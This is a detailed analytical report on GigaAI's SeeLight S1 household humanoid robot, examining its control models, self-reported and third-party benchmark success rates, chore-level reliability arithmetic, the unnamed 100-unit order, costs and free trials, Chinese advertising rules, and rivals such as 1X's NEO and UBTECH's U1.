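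The controller combines another 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with a 0.5-billion-parameter network for movement. It takes in the current image, a few recent ones, the small job, the joint positions and the predicted frame, and outputs a short series of arm movements. In training, the researchers mix a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ε* in varying proportions, *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, and the network learns to turn the noise back into the movement. In use, the network starts with pure noise and refines it into a movement that suits the scene. Once the robot has the hat, the planner can issue the next job, and the process repeats until the hat is on the hanger.

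As in GigaBrain-0.5M\*, the controller always receives the signal for progress and produces movements to match. The predictor doesn't compare several possible movements and reject the bad ones, though "prediction and evaluation" might suggest that it does.

This extra input helps more with some tasks than with others. A pair of PiPER arms never managed to wrap a gift when the researchers switched off the predictor's two signals, but succeeded in 80% of attempts with both on. Folding clothes worked every time in both cases, but the average time fell from 107 to 75 seconds with the signals on. The success rate for sorting cubes on the H01 rose from 40% to 55%.

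World models now play a smaller part in GigaAI's training data than its slogans suggest. A world model generated over 6,000 of the more than 10,000 hours of data used to train GigaBrain-0.5. For GigaBrain-0.7, world-model data made up 11% of about 37,000 hours, while recordings from real robots made up 55%.

### Success rates on the Maker H01

Ye, Sun and colleagues tested GigaBrain-0.7 in two ways on the H01. In the first, they trained it further on demonstrations of each task and compared it with other models given the same extra training. The table shows the full results for GigaBrain-0.7 and π0.5, the strongest competitor.

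| Task on the Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up and washing dishes | 100% | 40% |
| Storing household items | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Preparing and heating food | 85% | 50% |
| Kneading play-dough | 79.2% | 50% |
| Arranging tableware | 75.6% | 51.1% |
| Sweeping up rice | 45.8% | 25% |
| Sorting cubes | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Average | 74.1% | 45.2% |

These results make the June breakfast demonstration more believable, because its main chores, heating food and dealing with dishes, are among the model's best tasks here. GigaAI's earlier model, GigaBrain-0.1, scored 40% and 50% on them, so the software improved a lot in a short time. However, π0.5 is a competitor's model, and GigaAI ran the tests itself. It used its own robot, which was also the largest source of its model's training data, and this may explain part of the lead. On PiPER arms, which other laboratories also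 use, the averages were much closer, at 84.9% for GigaAI's model and 76.6% for π0.5.

The numbers are also less precise than the decimals imply, because the researchers typically made only 10 to 20 attempts per task. The perfect score for dishes is good evidence that the robot usually succeeds, but it doesn't rule out weekly failures.

The paper calls this comparison "single-task", which apparently means each row had its own specially trained version of the model. A general-purpose robot needs either one version that does everything or a dependable way to switch between versions.

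In the second kind of test, the researchers used GigaBrain-0.7 without further training for the task. When the objects and layouts resembled the training data, the H01 completed 58.3% of attempts on average. On three tasks in unfamiliar configurations (folding clothes, sorting items and heating food in a microwave), it averaged 13.3% and failed every attempt at one of them. In a similar comparison, the success rate of PiPER arms fell from 63.3% to 26.7%.

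The 13.3% success rate is the most important number in the paper for judging the claim that SeeLight S1 is general-purpose, because a robot new to a customer's kitchen faces much the same conditions as the H01 did in those tests. Figure's robot completed far more, about 56% of whole tasks in unseen homes, though the chores and rules were different. According to the paper, performance falls when objects, surroundings and tasks change together. A little training in the home might raise the success rate considerably, and GigaAI's on-site training in Wuhan suggests that the company depends on it.

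Developers had similar trouble with another company's model in November. Ant Lingbo, a Chinese robotics company, gave 15 teams its open model and 48 hours to adapt it to a real two-armed robot. The tasks included picking up fruit and vegetables, but the 647 demonstrations supplied lacked some of the objects, such as star fruit and green peppers, so contestants had to record more by operating the robot remotely, according to 智东西. After adding over a hundred demonstrations that didn't match the task well, one team failed to beat its first-round score. Training a robot for a new kitchen can therefore take time and judgement about which demonstrations to record, and most families have no engineer to help with this.

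In a third set of results from GigaBrain-0.7, training on further demonstrations gave an average success rate of 30% across four tasks. Reinforcement learning on recorded attempts raised it to 57.5%, and a further round with human corrections raised it to 100%. The tasks were packing a gift box, tying a cable tie, fitting a link and fitting a bearing, so three of the four are factory work. The paper leaves the details of how people intervened to a future report, and it is unclear how many hours of help each task took. Those hours matter little to a factory that fits thousands of identical bearings, but a household would need the same help for each of its chores.

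The researchers name the robots, tasks and objects used in the tests but don't name a home or mention residents, so the tests most likely took place in GigaAI's own rooms. The company recorded demonstrations for GigaBrain-0 in 14 kinds of place, including private homes, shops, offices, factories and laboratories.

### The ranking claims

GigaAI also cites benchmarks that other organisations run. In June, 智东西 reported that GigaBrain-0 had come first on RoboChallenge with a success rate of 67%, nearly 10 points ahead of π0.5.

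RoboChallenge is a good benchmark because it uses real robots that the competitors don't control. Companies submit their models remotely, and the organisers run them on 20 robots of four types. The main test, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks, and each model gets ten attempts per task, according to *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an outside audit of the benchmark's videos. That makes 300 attempts per model, far more than in GigaAI's own tests.

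GigaBrain-0.1 did rank first, at least in February, but its score then doesn't match the 67%. Wang and colleagues give the standings on 9 February as 51.67% for GigaBrain-0.1 and 42.67% for π0.5, or 155 and 128 successes in 300 attempts. The nine-point difference is about twice what chance alone would typically produce, so GigaBrain-0.1 probably was better. That gap also matches the "nearly 10 points" in the June claim, whereas 67% would have put GigaAI 24 points ahead of π0.5's February result.

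GigaAI's confirmed success rate is 51.67%. Perhaps the company improved its score to 67 by June and somebody left the old margin in the text, or 67 may have been a score for partial progress, which some robot benchmarks publish beside the success rate. A 67% success rate could have been possible by June. *RoboChallenge Annual Report Large Scale Real-Robot Evaluation for Embodied AI* (Chen, 2026) put the best model at about 60% in May. Chen sits on the benchmark's committee and manages Dexmal, the robotics company behind it.

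智东西 reported that by mid-November the top position on Table30 had changed hands several times within a year, and the best success rate had risen from a little over 40% to nearly 70%. A first place from February therefore doesn't show who leads in December. Even the leading model in mid-November failed about three in ten attempts at tabletop tasks.

Which kinds of task the models fail is just as relevant to housework. The best results Chen gives are 85% for simple picking, 40% for tasks with a sequence of steps, and 13.3% for soft objects. Stacking bowls is now easy for the models, but making a sandwich is still hard. These figures seem to date from early in the year, and results may have improved since. Even so, 13.3% is far below the near-perfect laundry folding in GigaAI's own tests, which suggests that results can depend heavily on who chooses the garments and prepares the robot.

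GigaAI also claims first place on RoboCasa365, but for different software. That software is GigaWorld-Policy, a model that learns to predict video and movements together, and there is no sign that it runs on the S1. The benchmark simulates 365 everyday tasks in 2,500 virtual kitchens. The paper that introduced it, *RoboCasa365*, includes results for four earlier models. The best, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, completed 43% of tasks that needed a single skill and 9.6% of the multi-step tasks it had seen in training. 智东西 gives no score for GigaWorld-Policy, so the model could have beaten these four and still failed most of the multi-step tasks.

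EBench, another simulated benchmark, includes long tasks and robots that move around. GigaBrain-0.7 completed 33.3% of its tasks, compared with 28.1% for π0.5, and had the best result among the publicly available models that Ye, Sun and colleagues compared. That ranking is respectable, but a buyer would care more about the low success rate.

Another reason for caution is that the June article contradicts itself. It gives GigaWorld-1 an overall score of 34 on the WorldArena benchmark, and in the same sentence calls it the first model to pass 60. A 2026 headline in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, *“世界第一”成标配 具身大模型榜单林立背后的含金量几何？*, also describes "world number one" as standard equipment for robot models and questions the value of the many rankings.

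### Fourteen chores in a day

Success rates multiply over the chores of a day just as they do over the steps of one chore, so a robot with a high success rate per chore can still fail often in a home. GigaAI's promotional video shows a day with roughly 14 chores. If the robot completes each chore 95% of the time and failures are independent, it completes all 14 on about 49% of days (0.95¹⁴). At 99% per chore, it completes them all on about 87% of days, so it still fails at least one chore about one day in eight.

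At GigaBrain-0.7's best household results on the H01, a robot that arranged the tableware, stored household items, heated food and washed the dishes once a day would complete all four chores on about 59% of days (0.756 × 0.917 × 0.85 × 1.00). This assumes it has practised every chore. At the 13.3% average success rate for unfamiliar settings, a robot given just two chores a day would complete both on fewer than 2% of days.

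Noticing failures and trying again can improve these odds a great deal. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time at first, always notices when it has failed, and can try once more with the same chance of success. Its success rate per chore rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 99.75%, and it completes all 14 chores on about 97% of days instead of 49%. If it notices only half of its failures, it completes them all on about 69% of days.

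GigaAI's researchers have worked on getting robots to recover from mistakes. In one of their examples, the lid of a box drops, the predictor's estimate of progress falls, and the robot retrieves the lid and continues. In another, a robot without a memory of recent images keeps repeating the same movement, while one with such a memory gets out of the loop. These are single examples, and the papers don't report how often the robots recover. Some failures, such as a broken glass or a burnt egg, also can't be fixed by trying again.

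Failures in a real home are unlikely to be independent, which can help or hurt. If a gripper fault ruins every chore on one day in 20 and everything works on the other 19, each chore still succeeds 95% of the time, but the whole list now succeeds on 95% of days. The family has fewer days with failures, but on those days every chore fails. Chores can also depend on each other. If the robot fails to empty the dishwasher in the morning, it has nowhere to put the dirty plates after lunch.

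The most troublesome shared cause may be the home. If a robot completes 99% of chores in nine homes out of ten, but only 59% in the tenth, where the kitchen is dark and the cupboards are unusual, the average is again 95%. Each of the nine families would have a perfect day about 87% of the time, while the tenth would have one about once in four years. An average over all homes hides the tenth family's results, so a company should publish results for each home.

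To complete all 14 chores on 95% of days, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.6% per chore, assuming no retries and independent failures. Demonstrating that rate with reasonable confidence takes around 820 attempts at a chore without a failure, and GigaAI's researchers typically made 10 to 20.

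## Whether anyone buys it: orders, prices and free trials

There is no evidence that any household has paid for a SeeLight S1. GigaAI says it has an order for 100 of the robots but hasn't named the buyer, and the families due to try them at home will pay nothing. The company can afford the free trials, because building 100 robots costs well under 1% of the money it raised between March and June 2026.

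### Five steps from prototype to product

A new household robot typically reaches the market in five steps. The maker demonstrates it, then offers free trials. Next, an institution such as a landlord, hotel or care home pays to have robots on its premises, but the people who live with them don't pay. Households then pre-order, often with a deposit. Finally, the maker delivers robots that households have bought, with a warranty and repair service. A delivered sale is much stronger evidence than the earlier steps, because a family that has paid will want its money back if the robot fails as often as the Maker H01 did in unfamiliar settings.

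| Step | SeeLight S1 in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Done, at the launch and in a model apartment |
| Free trial | Apparently begun in one Wuhan apartment complex, with an unknown number of robots |
| Placement that an institution pays for | Possible: GigaAI reports a 100-unit order but names no buyer |
| Household pre-order | No sign of one for the S1; GigaAI promised pre-orders for the S2 |
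| Delivered household sale | No sign of one |

Another Chinese company, UBTECH, opened household pre-orders for a companion robot, the U1, on the shopping site JD.com on 2 June. Four weeks later its founder, Zhou Jian, reported more than 11,000 orders across all sales channels, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026). UBTECH hadn't yet delivered any, so these were not completed sales either, but they show that a company with household customers can say where and when they ordered.

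CASAD's *China's First Humanoid Robot 7S Store in Hubei Province Generating Buzz* (2026) describes a robot dealership in Wuhan that offers sales, spare parts, servicing and training in new skills. It was already open three months before GigaAI unveiled the S1, but there is no sign that it now stocks the robot. Huang Quanzhou of the Hubei innovation centre, GigaAI's partner, told China Daily in June that the free trial would help to "explore a commercial model covering maintenance and after-sales services", so GigaAI presumably had no such model at the time.

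### The order for 100 robots

Zhu Zheng, who runs the SeeLight brand, discussed the order in an interview with the financial news service 中新经纬, reprinted by 网易 as *【百家民企说】极佳视界朱政：家庭机器人售价5至10万较合理* (2026). He says the robots will go first to the Optics Valley apartments (光谷之寓) in Wuhan, and that operation at scale will begin in the third quarter. He does not name a buyer or give a price or payment date.

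GigaAI is much more open about its industrial customers. In June it named the carmaker FAW's tooling company, where Maker H01 robots unload boxes, and Longsheng Technology, a car-parts maker with which it plans to deploy 1,000 robots over three years. *极佳视界或赴港IPO，冲“世界模型第一股”* (周, 2026) also lists the retailer JD.com and the postal courier EMS as customers. None of them is an obvious buyer of housework robots for a block of flats. The household buyer may have asked for confidentiality, but GigaAI often announces firsts and would probably have named an impressive customer.

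The most likely buyer is the operator of the apartments, or a public body connected with them, because the robots go there first. A landlord could provide a robot as an appliance, like a washing machine. The Hubei innovation centre is another possible buyer because it has bought from GigaAI before. The order could also be internal, with no outside money involved. GigaAI has one company in Beijing and another in Wuhan that runs the household trials, and either could order robots from the other.

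The order's relation to the free trial is also unclear. The trial was also to involve 100 robots and start in the same quarter. GigaAI has never mentioned 200 robots, so these are probably the same machines. If so, either an institution is paying for robots that families use for free, or GigaAI is describing its own plan to place the robots as an "order".

GigaAI probably still owns the robots. In its Chinese statements, it promises 规模化运营 ("operation at scale"), which fits running a fleet better than delivering robots to buyers. Dou wrote in English that GigaAI would begin "mass delivery", which sounds like shipping to customers, but the difference may have come from translation. Even if GigaAI runs the robots, a landlord could have bought them.

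It is unknown how many of the 100 robots are in use. GigaAI's August promotional text on 中华网 gives no figure, and the company would have had good reason to say so if all of them had been in use.

### Dates promised and dates met

The press gave several dates for the S1's arrival in homes, and only one of them was clearly met.

| Date | What was due | Source | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
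| End of May 2026 | First 100 robots in employees' homes | humanoid.guide | Tests began on 31 May, with an unknown number of robots |
| Early June 2026 | First 100 robots already in household tests | Shen and Du | Doubtful: Zhu told them that homes would open in the third quarter |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Free trial of 100 robots in ordinary households | People's Daily Online | Some robots at work in the apartments by August; no sign of all 100 |
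| First half of 2027 | Free placements in Wuhan | humanoid.guide | Not yet due |
| June 2027 | Robot in shops at about $15,000 | humanoid.guide | Not yet due |

On 28 May, TraeAI listed 31 May as the day people could start trying the robot, and Science and Technology Daily later confirmed that testing in the apartments began that day. GigaAI therefore started on time, but this doesn't show that 100 robots arrived.

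The "employees' homes" were probably the same Optics Valley apartments, since someone could easily shorten "housing for high-tech workers" to that phrase. If the residents work for companies other than GigaAI, the test is more independent than humanoid.guide's account suggests, though they are still an unusual group.

The timing of the free placements is less clear, because two accounts differ by at least a quarter. GigaAI may have planned to place robots with a first group of families in the third quarter of 2026 and run a wider programme across Wuhan in early 2027. That would explain the difference, but no spokesman has described such a timetable. Or the company may have brought the trial forward after the launch attracted so much attention.

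### What GigaAI offered the trial families

People's Daily Online reported that by 8 June, more than 2,000 people had written to GigaAI's account on the messaging service WeChat to ask for a place. One was a working woman caring for two children and elderly parents. A couple, both aged 75, wanted help with cooking and cleaning, reminders to take their medicine, and someone to chat with. Another person had two dogs and two cats and wondered whether a robot could cope with the mess.

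There were at least 20 applicants for each of the 100 robots. This is good evidence of interest in a robot that does housework, but weak evidence of sales, because applying took only a message. At the November exhibition in Wuzhen, a woman with back pain told 人民日报海外版 that a massage robot had eased her pain, and that she would wait for the price to fall before considering one for her home.

Zhu said that GigaAI would choose households to reflect real life and cover "diverse family structures". The Optics Valley apartments probably can't provide that variety on their own, because a complex for high-tech workers is unlikely to have many 75-year-old couples. Zhu said the robots would go to the apartments "first", so the trial may include other homes later.

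The company promised families guidance on using the robot and ways to give feedback. In return, and with their informed consent, it would collect the data the camera-equipped robot generates during its tasks. Ye Yun, who heads research at the Wuhan company, said GigaAI would use the data only for product research and improvement, including checking functions, finding faults and developing upgrades.

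GigaAI had yet to release the full terms of the free trial. A family would still need to know how long it could keep the robot, how quickly someone would repair it, who would pay for a broken window or a flooded bathroom, and whether it could buy the robot when the trial ends. If families can buy it, the share that do would be better evidence of demand than any number of messages.

### What the robot costs, and what it might sell for

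In the June interview, Zhu said it cost nearly 200,000 yuan (about $29,600) to have a contract manufacturer assemble one robot. He expected this to fall below 100,000 yuan in less than a year, once the company ships more than a thousand robots annually. GigaAI's survey found that the public considers 50,000 to 100,000 yuan an acceptable price. People's Daily Online doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the question they answered, and respondents may have had in mind a robot that does every chore reliably.

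There is no sign that GigaAI has set a retail price for the S1. The shop price of about $15,000 in humanoid.guide's account is probably GigaAI's target cost for making the robot, misreported as a price. The ceiling for that target is 100,000 yuan, which was worth about $14,800 at the time. The two are easy to confuse because 100,000 yuan is also the top of the acceptable price range for customers.

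A robot that costs 100,000 yuan to make can't profitably sell for 100,000. Suppose 30% of the price has to cover everything except manufacturing, including delivery, repairs and the shop's share. The price would then be 100,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 143,000 yuan, well above the range in the survey. At the present manufacturing cost, it would be about 286,000 yuan. GigaAI would need to make the robot for 70,000 yuan to sell it at 100,000, or for 35,000 to sell it at 50,000.

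The manufacturing cost target is believable because parts are getting cheaper. In August, 香港商報 ran a headline about a seven-jointed arm from the Chinese robot maker Unitree starting at 9,900 yuan. Two such arms, if strong and precise enough for housework, would use only a fifth of a 100,000-yuan budget, though exhibitors in November put the production cost of a single massage-robot arm at 30,000 yuan. Unitree and others also sell whole humanoids for less than 100,000 yuan, but Zhu argues that robots built to perform need simpler control software than household robots do.

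Reaching a thousand robots a year may be harder. The Longsheng plan averages about 333 a year. Adding the whole household order brings that to 433, less than half of what Zhu's forecast requires. This total includes Maker robots, which may well count because the Maker H01 and the S1 probably share parts, and that would lower the cost of both. GigaAI would still need several hundred more orders a year, and households are unlikely to place them before the price falls.

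The assembly figure excludes software, which adds a large cost. Zhu said that leading start-ups spend several hundred million yuan a year on training models. If GigaAI spent 300 million yuan in a year and shipped 1,000 robots, training would cost 300,000 yuan per robot, more than the hardware does now. With 100,000 robots a year, it would cost 3,000 yuan each. GigaAI can spread the expense across its factory and driving businesses, but at that level of spending, selling a few hundred household robots wouldn't pay for their software.

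### Who pays for the trial

The 100 trial robots cost 20 million yuan to make, at 200,000 yuan each, and selling them all at 100,000 yuan each would recover only half of that. The 20 million yuan is about 0.6% of the 3.5 billion yuan GigaAI raised in three months. Even if engineers, repairs and insurance cost four times as much as the robots, the total would be 100 million yuan, or less than 3%. GigaAI can therefore run the trial without any income from it, and the trial's existence is not evidence that anyone is willing to pay.

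GigaAI raised about 1 billion yuan in March, 1.5 billion in April and 1 billion in June. Investors in the June round included Singapore's Lion Partners Capital, a Chinese-Belgian fund and the car-parts maker Wanxiang Qianchao. GigaAI planned to spend that round on data, algorithms and foundation models, and on deploying robots in homes and factories, according to 证券时报's *极佳视界再获10亿元B2轮融资 加速生产力场景规模化落地*. Unless an institution is paying for the household trial, the investors are funding it.

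They may be content with that, because the trial produces data. GigaAI expected to have a million hours of training data by the end of 2026, and 智东西 lists the S1 among the machines that collect it. If 100 robots each worked eight hours a day for 90 days, they would record 72,000 hours, about 7% of that goal. The real number is probably much lower, since few homes have eight hours of chores a day. The recordings could still be valuable for their variety, because an occupied flat has clutter and interruptions that a training room lacks.

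A stock-market listing would give GigaAI another reason to publicise an order, because even a hundred-unit order worth a tiny sum suggests to investors that the household business has begun. In July its chief executive, Huang Guan, told Bloomberg that the company was discussing a share sale in Hong Kong as early as 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *世界模型开发商极佳视界最快今年上市，IPO前估值30亿美元* (2026). He said a new funding round, then nearly complete, would value GigaAI at $3 billion, or roughly 20 billion yuan, about twice the valuation it had passed in April. He wouldn't say whether the company had approached any banks, and it is unclear whether it has since applied to list.

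A Hong Kong listing could also reveal more about the order. Companies selling shares there normally publish a prospectus with their revenue and details of their largest customers. If GigaAI's reported revenue from household robots, readers could tell whether anyone had paid for the S1, and perhaps whether the buyer was connected with the company.

### SeeLight S2 and the furniture malls

GigaAI promised that real households could pre-order a "founder's edition" of its next model, SeeLight S2, when it launched in the third quarter. The S2 seems to have missed that date, as there is no sign that either the robot or the pre-orders had appeared by early December.

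GigaAI did launch a robot that quarter, the two-legged Maker L01. 香港商報 reported that it weighs 42 kilograms, runs at up to four metres a second and can turn somersaults, and that the company offers it for research and robot competitions. In June, Zhu had complained that the industry paid too much attention to measures such as how high a robot can somersault, and too little to the "brain" that housework requires. The L01 was an odd choice to launch in the quarter promised for the S2, though it doesn't prove that GigaAI has put the household line aside.

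The delay matters because GigaAI expects more from the later models. In its June funding announcement, reprinted in 中华网's *极佳视界再获10亿B2轮融资持续领跑世界模型驱动的物理AGI* (2026), GigaAI says the S1 drew a strong public response but hopes the S2 and S3 will bring the consumer breakthrough. GigaAI apparently never expected the S1 to be the model most households would buy.

The partnership with Red Star Macalline, the furniture-mall chain, may give GigaAI a different way to find a paying customer. Zhu and Sun Shaoyan, GigaAI's vice-president for products, visited the chain's headquarters on 24 June. 中华网 reported that the two companies agreed to develop home-robot projects together, starting with a pilot in one mall. Red Star Macalline could offer GigaAI a nationwide network of malls, wealthy customers and a business that fits out whole homes. Its showrooms are also useful places for a robot to practise, since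 they have sofas and kitchens but nobody living in them.

The partners planned to have robots greet shoppers, and by late August they were also considering shops where people could try the robots. But the August announcement may be describing the June meeting again, since it has the same people visiting the same headquarters and reaching the same kind of "consensus". Neither announcement mentions a contract, a fee or a pilot already under way. If the chain pays for the robots, GigaAI will have an institutional customer, but one that uses them to greet shoppers rather than do housework.

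Starting outside private homes is common in the industry. Huang Qingqiu, chief technology officer of the robotics company Moqi (墨奇智能), told a forum in November that the home is the end point for such robots but that hotels and serviced apartments are more realistic places to start, 人民日报海外版 reported. Huang Quanzhou expects humanoids to become more common in high-end residential communities and care homes within one to three years, and to enter ordinary homes in growing numbers over five years and beyond. GigaAI's own partner therefore expects humanoids to spread much more slowly than a shop launch in June 2027 might suggest.

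### Can a free trial be commercial?

One argument for calling the S1 commercial is that GigaAI is a business developing a product for sale. Journalists use the word this way to distinguish a company's robot from a university's, and in this sense the S1 has been commercial since GigaAI unveiled it. A free trial is also an ordinary part of launching a product, and GigaAI has a target cost, a survey of acceptable prices and a consumer brand.

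If "commercial" only means developed by a company, it also covers prototypes that never go on sale. "First commercial household humanoid" would then mean roughly the first one that a company developed, but readers are likely to imagine something they could buy.

The families are closer to volunteers in a product test than to customers. GigaAI uses what the robots record for its own research, and would otherwise have to pay people to produce the recordings. It could also argue that providing this data makes the families customers, since many commercial websites charge their users nothing. The comparison is weak because those websites earn money from advertisers, whereas GigaAI has announced no income from the recordings.

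The 100-unit order is a better argument that the S1 is commercial. If the operator of the Optics Valley apartments paid GigaAI for robots, the S1 would be a commercial product even with residents using it for free, just as a lift is when a landlord buys it for tenants. GigaAI could establish this by naming the buyer and confirming the payment. The S1 would then have an institutional customer, but still no household that had bought one with its own money.

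## Humanoid robots sold to households by other companies

Two Japanese companies sold humanoid robots to households long before GigaAI existed. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries put Wakamaru on sale in 2005, and SoftBank began selling Pepper to consumers in 2015, though neither robot did housework. 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid meant for chores, almost seven months before GigaAI unveiled SeeLight S1, but by early December 2026 there was no confirmed delivery of a NEO to a paying household.

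### What a "first" has to specify

At launch, GigaAI claimed that the SeeLight S1 was the first general-purpose household humanoid robot in China. It did not specify whether "first" meant the first to be unveiled, pre-ordered, paid for or delivered, which readers need to know to check the claim.

GigaAI unveiled the S1 on 20 May 2026, 13 days before UBTECH opened pre-orders for its companion robot, the U1. GigaAI was ahead of UBTECH if the unveiling counts, but behind if the test is household orders, because there is no sign that GigaAI has taken any for the S1.

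In its launch announcement, UBTECH (2026) calls the U1 series the world's first full-size "ultra-bionic" humanoids designed for mass production. This is a narrow class, since "ultra-bionic" is UBTECH's term for lifelike skin, faces and movement, which most humanoid makers don't attempt.

In *NEO Factory*, published on 30 April 2026, 1X thanks early customers for trusting it to deliver "the world's first home humanoid to their doorstep", though it had not yet shipped them any robots.

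### What Chinese advertising rules ask for

China's Advertising Law bans terms such as "national-level", "highest-level" and "best", and advertisers that use them risk a fine of 200,000 to 1 million yuan. The law doesn't list "first", but it also bans similar terms. In February 2023 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces the law, issued guidelines that exempt factual statements about order in time or place. The statement must be limited to a specific time, territory or similar condition, and must not mislead consumers or disparage competitors.

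The law also makes advertisers responsible for the truth of their advertisements. Any data, surveys or quotations they cite must be accurate, and the advertisement must give the source and any limits on scope or period. A company doesn't need a certificate before it calls a product first, but it should have evidence ready in case a regulator asks. For a household robot, good evidence would be a definition of the product class, a dated search for earlier products and a record of the sale or delivery, such as a sales contract or delivery note.

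GigaAI's launch claim comes fairly close to meeting the exception because it names a territory and a class. Adding a date and an event would make it checkable. The August claim, about the first consumer robot brand "operated at scale" in homes, is much weaker because it names no territory or date, and "at scale" could mean almost any number of robots.

It is less certain that the Advertising Law applies to these statements. The law covers direct or indirect promotion of goods and services, so it probably excludes an answer to a reporter's question but may include promotional text on a news portal. GigaAI could argue that it wasn't advertising the S1, because the robot isn't for sale. That argument might not be enough, since the texts also promote the SeeLight brand, and China's law against unfair competition separately prohibits false or misleading commercial claims. No regulator appears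 to have examined GigaAI's claims.

### What 1X offers with NEO

NEO is the S1's closest rival, because 1X designed it for chores and is selling it to private households. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it on 28 October 2025. NEO has legs, so unlike the S1, it also meets the stricter definition of a humanoid. It weighs about 30 kilograms and can carry 25. Its body is soft and its motors pull on tendons, which is meant to keep its movements gentle around people.

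Buyers could pay $20,000 for "Early Access", which included priority delivery in 2026, or subscribe for $499 a month and receive the robot later. 1X planned to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and to start in other markets from 2027. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that the subscription has a six-month minimum, so the smallest commitment is $2,994. A subscriber's payments would reach the purchase price after about 40 months.

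GigaAI would find it hard to match these prices. In June, it paid about $29,600 to have a single S1 assembled, nearly 50% more than a customer pays for a NEO. But 1X may be selling its first robots at a loss, so NEO isn't necessarily cheaper to make.

1X promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. Owners could also schedule a list of chores, such as folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying. For chores the robot didn't know, they could book a 1X "Expert", which The Robot Report calls a teleoperator, to guide it remotely.

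The company's descriptions differ on how much NEO can do alone. Jang and colleagues list folding laundry among the jobs NEO takes on at the press of a button or a spoken command. On the order page, 1X promises only "basic autonomy" at delivery and uses laundry as its example of a complex task for which an Expert supervises the robot. A customer who wants NEO mainly for laundry will probably need remote help at first.

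### How NEO performed for an outside reviewer

A Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO around the time of its launch. According to Merritt, the robot did none of the tasks in that test autonomously, and it sometimes falls over. For complicated chores such as cleaning the bathroom or vacuuming, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset would have to control the robot and see through its cameras.

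NEO is a real product even with remote operation. 1X told buyers about it before they ordered, and a family may not care who controls the robot as long as the dishes are clean. But the family is then paying partly for a remote worker, and the test is no evidence that NEO's software is general-purpose. GigaAI has disclosed less about the S1, so it is unclear how the two robots would compare if both companies logged every intervention.

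The test is also more than a year old, and 1X has worked on the software since. In January, 1X (2026) announced a world model that it says lets NEO attempt new requests using what it has learned from internet video and robot recordings. The company says this works even with objects and places new to the robot. If it works reliably, NEO would need far fewer Experts.

*Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026), an outside assessment from July, praised NEO's new hands, which can sense touch, control their force and resist water. Vargas still thought the robot needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Better hands help a robot handle glasses and plates, but it can still misjudge which plate is dirty or where it belongs.

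### Ten thousand orders and no confirmed delivery

1X says customers booked 10,000 NEOs in five days, its entire production capacity for the following year. The orders are evidence of demand from individuals, not from institutions paying to place robots in homes, because 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* apply to the person placing the order, for both purchases and subscriptions.

But a pre-order is not a completed sale. The $200 deposit is 1% of the purchase price and fully refundable. Ten thousand deposits total $2 million, compared with $200 million for 10,000 sales at full price. In April, 1X said it had opened pre-orders partly to learn who wanted a NEO and where they lived, so that it could plan production. The deposits therefore served partly as a market survey, though they required more of people than GigaAI's free trial, which they could request by sending a message.

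By then 1X had started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, with a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that 1X planned to start shipping to customers in 2026. 1X told customers that some would get their robots that year and others later. It gave its own staff priority for the robots it was then producing, to speed up development and testing in homes.

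By the end of April, 1X had made 17,000 motors at the factory, which gives an idea of how many NEO robots it could have built. 1X says it installs a motor for each of the 22 independent movements in a NEO hand, so each robot needs 44 for its hands. If the 17,000 include hand motors, they would be enough for the hands of about 386 robots, with none left for the arms and legs. In that case, 1X was still far from filling 10,000 orders. If they are only the larger body motors, they would be enough for more robots.

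1X's first deliveries of NEO to private customers were due by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In September, China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) described NEO as open for reservations. On 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) called it "upcoming" and noted that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had promised robots in homes by the end of the year. 1X could still keep that promise by delivering even a small number of robots in December.

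Koetsier's article is about a video that 1X's chief designer, Dar Sleeper, shared of a factory-reject NEO head sitting above some books. When someone asked it to pick a film, it turned on the television and started *The Lord of the Rings*. Other employees had begun using such heads to control devices in their homes. This is a clever use for a reject, but a $20,000 robot has to do more than a smart speaker, and controlling devices requires none of the difficult abilities that housework does.

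In June 2026 GigaAI claimed that the S1 was the *world's* first general-purpose humanoid to enter real homes, but 1X already had a home testing programme for its employees. On 30 April 1X wrote that it was expanding this "internal home testing program" because more employees needed NEOs, so the programme existed at least a month before the S1's apartment tests began on 31 May. GigaAI could fairly object that a robot company's employees are not an ordinary household, but it would then need to say who lived in its own test apartments. It could also object that NEO isn't general-purpose, but that objection applies to the S1 too, since neither company has shown that its robot can do many different chores in unfamiliar homes.

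### UBTECH's U1 and its disputed deliveries

UBTECH sells the U1 as a companion. Chang (2026) reported in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* that the robot has silicone skin, makes eye contact and holds conversations, and that staff at the launch said only adults could buy it. UBTECH's list of uses includes emotional support, reception work, elder care, tourism and "premium domestic service applications". The last of these might include housework, but the company doesn't name any chores.

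The price of UBTECH's U1 varies widely by version. The cheapest, the U1 Lite, costs 119,800 yuan (about $17,600), but UBTECH describes it as a "semi-torso edition". The U1 Pro, which has a full body, costs 169,800 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026). The U1 Ultra, which has a wider range of movement, costs 880,000 or 990,000 yuan, with the male version at the higher price.

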